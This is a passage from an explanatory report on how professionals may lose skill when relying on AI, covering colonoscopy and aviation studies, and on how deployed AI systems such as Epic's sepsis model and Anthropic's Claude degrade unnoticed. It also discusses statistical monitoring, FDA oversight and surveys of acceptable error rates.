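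The study's main weakness was its lack of a control group. If detection had also fallen that winter at Polish centres without AI, the suspension of screening would be the likely cause. Replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

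*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Doctors judge the size by eye, and the measure includes polyps that are not adenomas.

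The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was still above its starting level, at 36.3%, after they stopped using AI, but mainly because the doctors who usually find more polyps did more of the colonoscopies in that phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

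The results for less experienced doctors can't rule out a loss of skill. Their colonoscopies in the last phase came an average of about 17 months after those in the first, so they may have lost some skill from using AI and made up for it with ordinary experience. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland, and its results differ less from the Polish ones than the two studies' conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 0.76, the bottom of the Norwegian interval, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The top of the Polish interval, 0.89, would mean a fall from 28.4% to about 26%. So a loss of 2 to 5 points is consistent with both studies. By my calculation from the published intervals, a gap as large as the one between the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 and the Norwegian 0.93 would arise by chance about 7%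 of the time if the true effects were equal.

The Norwegian trial was also smaller than it needed to be. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group and said this would give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. Detecting that change with that probability takes about 1,370 by the standard formula. The experienced doctors did more than planned, but fewer than 1,100 in each phase.

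The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would make sense if the Polish doctors had only become less careful in their searching. A brief lapse at the start of the last Norwegian phase would hardly affect the average for the whole phase.

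A lasting loss of skill should grow with use of AI, and the Norwegian results are reassuring on this point. The experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of about 180 colonoscopies with AI before they stopped using it. The Polish doctors averaged about 39, not counting some AI-assisted colonoscopies that the study left out.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. It tracked changes over time with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls steadily if a doctor's results stay above or below the expected level. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had high detection rates at the start appeared to improve, and the others showed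 no significant change.

Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the group without AI, which might mean that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Because these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, they thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation than missed cancers. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the matching did not make the groups fully comparable.

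| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI | 4,712, half with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | Before starting AI and after giving it up | In some rooms, while using AI in others |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
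| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

These studies make it unlikely that experienced endoscopists suffer a large, lasting loss of skill within months of starting to use AI. A loss of a few points is still possible, and so is reduced attention while the AI is in use.

### Why a doctor would not notice

Suppose that a doctor's adenoma detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. She now finds an adenoma in about one fewer patient out of every 17, or roughly one fewer every three weeks if she does 300 colonoscopies a year. Nothing alerts her to the missed adenoma, because the colon looks healthy to her. If the adenoma becomes a cancer, it will probably do so years later.

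Her statistics will not help much either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

colonoscopies before the change and the same number after it. With rates of 28.4% and 22.4%, *n* is about 820. At 300 a year, she would need nearly three years of records from before the AI and nearly three more from after it. If she compared just one year with the next, she would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the fall.

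One of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 36.1% of 216 patients before using AI and 28.5% of 260 patients afterwards. That drop is larger than the Polish average, but a change that large in either direction would happen by chance about 8% of the time in a doctor whose skill had not changed. The detection rate fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three.

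A clinic can detect a decline in performance sooner by pooling its doctors' results. Nineteen doctors who each do 300 colonoscopies a year will together reach 820 in less than two months. However, the pooled rate does not show which doctors have declined, and the Polish study shows how easily a change in patients can distort a comparison over time.

Tests with known answers need fewer cases. A clinic could show doctors recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every polyp, much as the hospital could plant errors in medication sheets. About 80 polyps before AI becomes routine and 80 after would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. But a recording doesn't test how well a doctor steers the camera, and people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

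### Results with the AI switched on

Much larger field studies have measured only how professionals do with AI available. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American hospitals for military veterans. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell slightly at 97 that did not. These figures can't show what doctors at the 42 facilities would now find without AI. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide a lack of skill until the AI was removed.

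The evidence from radiology has a similar gap. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support reduced screen readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), so there was no sign that more cancers were being missed. But fewer readings also give radiologists less practice, and the trial did not test them without AI afterwards. Sánchez's October 2026 review cites only the Polish colonoscopy study as direct evidence on doctors' unaided performance after using AI, and does not include the Norwegian trial.

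*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the evidence on deskilling in software engineering as limited to industry data on code and developers' own reports. Data on code can show, for example, that programmers now copy more or revise less, but not whether they could still find a bug on their own. A company could learn more by periodically giving its developers an unfamiliar bug to fix without AI and comparing the results with those from before it adopted the tools.

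### What airline pilots kept

Airlines have worried about the same problem for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use and recording their mistakes. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

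The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, although most said they rarely or never flew without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. When they had to do so in the simulator, they were a little rusty but made few serious errors.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without their usual navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had trouble working out where they were and what needed to happen next.

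The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. When one altimeter gave a false reading, the five pilots who failed to check the others all strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

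Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. A 1971 study that they cite provides stronger evidence on this point. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' handling of the controls had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the flight had deteriorated significantly.

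The pilots in the simulator had not stopped flying, and they were supposed to follow what the automation was doing. If they had all followed it closely, their mental skills might have stayed fresh. Those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, although this correlation doesn't show which caused which. Likewise, a pharmacist who reads AI drafts may keep more of her skill if she works out the dose herself instead of only looking for something odd.

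Regulators were already encouraging manual flying. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a US safety alert, reported an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. In Europe, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) covered the same subject. Both documents were only advisory. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes, in discussing the 2009 crash of Air France 447, that the airlines' trade association also recommended regular manual flying.

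By 2017, when the FAA issued the alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, American airlines had to include more manual flying in their training, such as recovering from a stall and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. The alert encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed, sometimes from takeoff to landing. It advised against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. Most of the added exercises involve controlling the aircraft, though the pilots in the simulator had more trouble with navigating and diagnosing faults.

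### Practising without AI

In medicine, this kind of practice is mostly still at the proposal stage. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to audit doctors' performance separately with and without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons take periodic tests without AI, following aviation's model. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, recommends basic competence in standard endoscopy and continuous monitoring of performance.

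If the AI was helping patients, turning it off takes that benefit away. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection averaged 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. In the American veterans' hospitals, the gain was about 5 points after allowing for the change at facilities without AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covered 17,604 procedures in routine practice, found a gain of only about 2 points.

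If a doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year turned the AI off one day in five, these figures suggest she would find adenomas in one to five fewer patients a year. Most of the missed adenomas would probably be tiny. The study of routine practice found no improvement in detecting advanced adenomas with AI, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI at all.

The hospital's pharmacists can practise without putting patients at risk by writing sheets for past patients and comparing them with corrected versions. Each practice sheet would take $60 of a pharmacist's time, so doing one for every 20 real sheets would add $3 to the cost of each real sheet. With a 2% error rate and a loss of $50,000 per missed error, each percentage point of the catch rate is worth $10 a sheet. The practice would pay for itself if it kept the catch rate from falling by a third of a point.

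It is uncertain whether practising without AI would prevent a decline, because none of these studies randomly assigned professionals to do so. The Polish doctors did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the later period. If AI nevertheless made them worse, an occasional day without it may not help much. The Japanese doctors also alternated and did not decline, but the study had no comparison group that always used AI. The pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings coped no better with the simulated failures than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures, so the hospital's practice sheets should include unusual patients and drugs.

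*Training future endoscopists* (2026) suggests that trainees meet clear benchmarks for finding polyps unaided before they start to use AI. The experiments in which novices learned less with AI partly support this. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it, so trainees who have to wait for AI may miss more polyps in the meantime. An experienced colleague watching the screen could catch some of these and point them out to the trainee.

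## How AI systems in use get worse without anyone noticing

Even if the hospital's pharmacists keep their skills, the AI they check can get worse. The hospital might approve the system at a 2% error rate and find two years later that the rate is 4%. The patients or the drugs may have changed, or the supplier may have replaced or adjusted the model. The computers that run the model may have developed a fault. Staff may also have started giving the system harder work because it did well on easy work.

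An AI system's error rate can double without any change to the system if staff give it harder work. Suppose it gets 1% of ordinary sheets wrong and 11% of sheets for patients who take many drugs. If one sheet in ten is for such a patient, the overall error rate is 2%. If staff come to trust the system and use it for more of these patients, so that they account for three sheets in ten, the rate rises to 4%. Rerunning the original trial would still give 2%. The hospital could see the change only if it recorded what kinds of sheet its staff request.

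### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat better if they recognise it early. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's medical-record software. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not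 given antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had counted the sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking out patients whose doctors are already worried. The Michigan team excluded scores the model produced after doctors had acted. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

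The study appeared three years after the model's release, which shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed. The findings don't show that the model got worse, since it may have been just as weak at release.

The evidence of change is better from the start of the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the third week after. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But hospitals can count alerts with very little effort,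 and can use the count to detect that their cases have changed.

Epic's model is not public, so Yang, Karstens and colleagues, in *AI Gone Astray*, built imitations from its published list of inputs. They trained these on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. By 2017–2019 the AUC of their neural network had fallen from 0.729 to 0.525, hardly better than guessing. The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new set of diagnosis codes, which were absent from the network's training data. The AUC of a version that did not use diagnosis codes fell only from 0.716 to 0.671.

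Yang and colleagues also tried logistic regression, the simpler method that Epic's original model used. Its AUC fell from 0.706 to 0.626 with the codes and from 0.715 to 0.633 without them, so the new codes can't explain that decline. A change in when doctors took laboratory samples may have contributed. The imitations show that a model can decay if nobody retrains it, but they are weak evidence about Epic's own product. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model in real use, at American veterans' hospitals, whose alerts became less likely to be right over time.

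Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. The company started work on it in February 2021, before the critical study came out, and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84.

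The new version still raises many false alarms. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert level needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

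A warning system that is already in use is also hard to evaluate. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both. A false alert could therefore be counted as correct. The number of sepsis cases did not rise noticeably when the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

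Suppliers of language models replace them far more often than Epic replaced its sepsis model. An early study of the effects, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

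Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the prime-number test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail the coding test even if the code was correct. The study showed that the model's behaviour had changed a great deal, but not that the model had lost any ability.

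These models are now obsolete, but the distinction between changed formatting and lost accuracy is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. If a hospital's software copies drafts straight into patient records, a change in formatting could cause serious trouble even if the model is as accurate about drugs as before. A one-line change to the software might fix the formatting, but it would not restore lost accuracy.

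### Three faults in August 2025

Output can also get worse even when nobody meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the computer systems that run its Claude models, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 16 September, later on Amazon's cloud | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
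| Stray characters and errors in the output | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers misrouted many more requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was rarer for Claude on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004%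 on Google's.

The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug affected how the model chooses the next *token*, a word or part of one. A language model calculates a probability for each possible token, then chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The workaround had hidden this bug in the way Bainbridge called camouflage. The bug appeared or disappeared depending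 on what else the computer was doing, even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late August. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed a fix or workaround for each, 38 days after the first fault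 began.

Average quality was a poor guide because it combined the affected requests with the unaffected ones. Suppose that going to the wrong server raised a request's error rate from 2% to 4%. When 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would have risen only to 2.016%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, testers would have needed to grade about 12 million answers from before the fault and 12 million from after it began. Even when 16% of requests were affected, they would have needed about 32,000 from each period. If they had sorted the answers by type of server, about 1,140 from each type would have been enough.

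Anthropic's account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself and omits how much worse the affected answers were. It gives the share of requests affected for only one of the three faults, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many bad answers users received.

### Three more changes in 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 is again Anthropic's, perhaps only because the company publishes more about its faults than others do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

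On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. The company's tests had shown only slightly worse results with less reasoning. It told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it from most of them. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

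The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at AMD, a chipmaker, had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

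After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems customers use. Its tests still failed at first to reproduce the 2026 problems. The earlier faults were in the servers and the later ones in the product, but in both cases the company's tests did not closely match what its customers were using. It has since said more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

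### Charting a slow decline

The hospital can look for a slow rise in errors with a cumulative sum chart, which Okumura and colleagues used to follow Japanese endoscopists. An auditor checks a random sample of sheets each day and updates a running score. Each error raises the score, and each correct sheet lowers it slightly, though never below zero. If the score reaches a set limit, the hospital investigates.

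The size of each step depends on the change the hospital wants to catch. Suppose it wants to know if the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.693 to the score. A correct sheet is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.021. If the limit is 4, six errors in quick succession will set off the alarm, and so will ten errors among about 150 sheets.

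At an error rate of 2%, the score tends to drift down and stays near zero. At 4%, it rises on average by

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079

per sheet. At that pace it would take about 500 audited sheets to climb from zero to 4. The actual average is somewhat shorter, about 410, because the score can't fall below zero.

| True error rate | Average number of audits before the alarm |
|---|---|
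| 2% (false alarm) | 10,000 |
| 3% | 1,100 |
| 4% | 410 |
| 10% | 80 |

A limit of 3 would shorten the wait at 4% to about 290 audits, but it would also cause a false alarm about once every 3,400 audits.

If the hospital audits 20 of its 100 sheets a day, it will take about three weeks on average to discover that the error rate has doubled. If the pharmacists are still catching 80% of errors, about eight more wrong sheets than usual will have reached patients by then. The audits cost at least $400 a day if each takes as long as an ordinary check.

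A single chart can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 5% of sheets are for patients with failing kidneys, and the error rate for these patients rises from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%, so the chart raises an alarm after about 1,200 audits. A separate chart for kidney patients would raise one after about 35 audits of their sheets.

### When the auditors miss the errors too

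The chart includes only the errors that the auditors find. Suppose the AI's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, while the auditors go from finding every error to missing half. They still record 2%, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than if nothing had changed. If the AI's error rate stays at 2% and only the auditors get worse, they record 1%, and the AI appears to have improved.

More audits won't catch the AI's errors if the auditors would make the same ones. If both rely on the same outdated dosing table, the auditors will approve the AI's wrong doses however many they check. Audits by a second copy of the model have the same problem.

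The hospital should therefore also test its auditors with planted errors, as it does the pharmacists. If they find only 15 of 30, a recorded error rate of 2% probably means a true rate of about 4%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Like the pharmacists, auditors should judge each case before they read the draft, and they should keep in practice. The hospital should also keep the same definition of an error, or the recorded rate could change when the AI hasn't.

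### Fixed tests and fixed versions

The hospital can also keep a set of past cases with carefully checked answers and have the AI draft new answers to them every week. Because the cases never change, any lasting change in the results must come from the AI or the systems around it. Pharmacists check the answers only once, so the hospital can repeat the test even if they are away or have lost some of their skill.

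Small test sets give ambiguous results. If the AI gets 6 of 300 sheets wrong one week and 12 the next, its error rate appears to have doubled. But if nine sheets went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The hospital can get a clearer answer by drafting each sheet several times and by including more of the difficult cases, which an update is most likely to affect.

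The test requests also have to take the same route as real ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 300 sheets will send only two or three there on average. If every test request goes to the server that answered the first one, probably none will reach the wrong server.

A fixed set can't show that the patients have changed or that staff are requesting harder sheets, so the hospital still needs to audit current work. It should add new drugs to the set from time to time but keep the old cases so that it can compare results over the years.

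Some suppliers let customers keep a particular version of a model until they decide to switch, which engineers call *version pinning*. The hospital can then run its test set on a new version before any patient depends on it. Pinning protects against surprise updates to the model, but it would not have protected customers from Anthropic's 2025 faults, which affected existing models. It also would not have helped Claude Code users in 2026, because the changes were in the product around the model. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface avoided those changes.

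Keeping an old version can mean missing improvements. The organisations that still had Epic's first sepsis model in 2025 were using a version that did worse than its successor at all four health systems in the comparison. A hospital that chooses to stay on one version should set a date for testing the next one.

### What the FDA asks for after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. Its system was built for equipment that stays much the same after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers that want to change a device generally have to apply again. Since 2022, the law has let them instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will assess them. They can then make those changes without a new application.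 The FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans for AI is not binding.

Such plans deal with changes that the manufacturer intends. To find unexpected problems, the FDA relies heavily on adverse event reports. These are poorly suited to detecting silent degradation, because somebody has to notice a harm and suspect the device before reporting it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. Nobody knows how often people had used the devices without trouble, so the reports can't show whether any error rate was rising.

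The FDA is still working out what else to require. In September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee this. Its draft guidance covers managing AI devices throughout their life, including after approval (Citeline, *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*). In December 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported a new FDA contract for monitoring. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and had no central way to track their performance.

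As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that used generative AI, which includes language models. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that asked, among other things, how to monitor such devices once they are on the market. It proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

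The medication-sheet system might not count as a medical device. American law excludes software for administrative support, as well as some software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review themselves. If the FDA's rules don't cover the system, the hospital has to rely on its contract, which could require the supplier to announce every change in advance, including changes to instructions and default settings, and to mark each draft with the version of the model and software that produced it. When the alarm goes off, the hospital could then check whether the errors began with a particular version.

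## Surveys of what people accept and what they believe about their skills

Audits and planted errors cost money, so the hospital might prefer surveys. It could ask patients and staff how many wrong medication sheets they would accept, and ask its pharmacists whether they are losing skill. Surveys can be a decent guide to what people want and worry about, but a poor guide to how well anyone is checking.

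### How much error people say they would accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll on how many mistakes are acceptable in diagnosing osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. A Copenhagen hospital had just started using an AI system for this task, and the system misdiagnosed the first patient. The team didn't know how many such mistakes to allow, so at a radiology department meeting in February 2022 they asked how often radiologists and radiographers may make mistakes on the task, and then how often an AI may. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

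This informal phone poll of 45 people was open to secretaries and administrators too. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one respondent, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI and may have misread the question. The exclusion is defensible, but the published statistics imply that including the answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3, and that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9 points for each question, so the department had no agreed limit.

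The staff's limit for human readers was realistic. In an earlier study, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and the same AI had an error rate of 13%. So the staff would have accepted roughly the error rate of a typical human reader, but rejected an AI that did about as well. Lenskjold and colleagues don't think AI must always meet the stricter limit. A department short of radiologists might accept a slightly less accurate AI for simple, low-risk X-rays, so that its radiologists have time for harder scans. But the hospital can't use a poll about arthritic knees to learn how much error people would accept in a dose of blood thinner.

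People may also be bad at predicting what they will tolerate. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* followed British health workers before and after they began using AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers preferred false alarms to missed cancers and predicted they would accept some oversensitivity. After using the software, few found its oversensitivity acceptable.

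### Work and private life

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of an online panel in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of the 170 people who answered about both work and private life, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools they used for work, and 8.8% said the same of tools they used in private life. The shares who answered either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for private life.

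Respondents clearly put more importance on accuracy at work than in private life, since 29 chose the top answer only for work and three chose it only for private life. But the survey doesn't help much in setting an error limit, because it asked how important accuracy was, not how many errors people would accept, and left respondents to decide what "accurate" meant. The figures on missing answers also seem inconsistent. About 14% of the 300 people surveyed apparently skipped each question, so at most about 28% can have skipped one or both, yet 43% are missing from the comparison.

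Using AI at work is only a rough indicator that the stakes are high. Someone may use it at work to write a party invitation and at home to decide whether chest pain needs a doctor. The hospital's patients also read their medication sheets at home.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, women were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did. They accepted that people make mistakes, but most expected technology in health care not to, and they questioned why anyone would introduce an AI that did. For two women, the reason was instead that an AI could make the same mistake with many patients, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

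The two women have a good point, but it mainly supports limiting how many patients one fault can affect before somebody notices it. It doesn't by itself justify a lower average error rate.

Unclear responsibility also worries people. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 75% of American patients were concerned about who would be accountable if AI contributed to a bad outcome. The hospital can address this more directly by naming the person responsible for each sheet than by lowering the error rate. Fewer errors would mean fewer injured patients, but those still injured would have nobody to hold responsible.

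Some of the difference is probably bias. Lenskjold et al. suggest that people forgive colleagues partly because they like them, and that they feel no such goodwill toward an AI. This bias is hard to defend when the patient suffers the same harm either way.

The bias may be weaker than the Copenhagen poll suggests. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis, in which people compare combinations of features instead of rating each feature alone. The patients had an eye disease that can destroy central vision, and the decision was whether to treat them again. They cared far more about the error rate, and about whether anyone checked the result, than about whether a human or an AI decided. They hardly cared whether the checker was human or AI, although several commented that nobody should use AI for this at all.

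The different methods may explain much of the contrast. The eye patients had to give up one thing to get another, while the Copenhagen staff could ask for a better AI without giving anything up. A survey could separate the reasons by describing the same wrong dose to everyone and randomly varying whether a person or an AI wrote it, whether other patients got the same error, and whether somebody had signed for it.

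### Fear of losing skills

In June 2026 Scientific American reported that 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures come from the Wolters Kluwer survey, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

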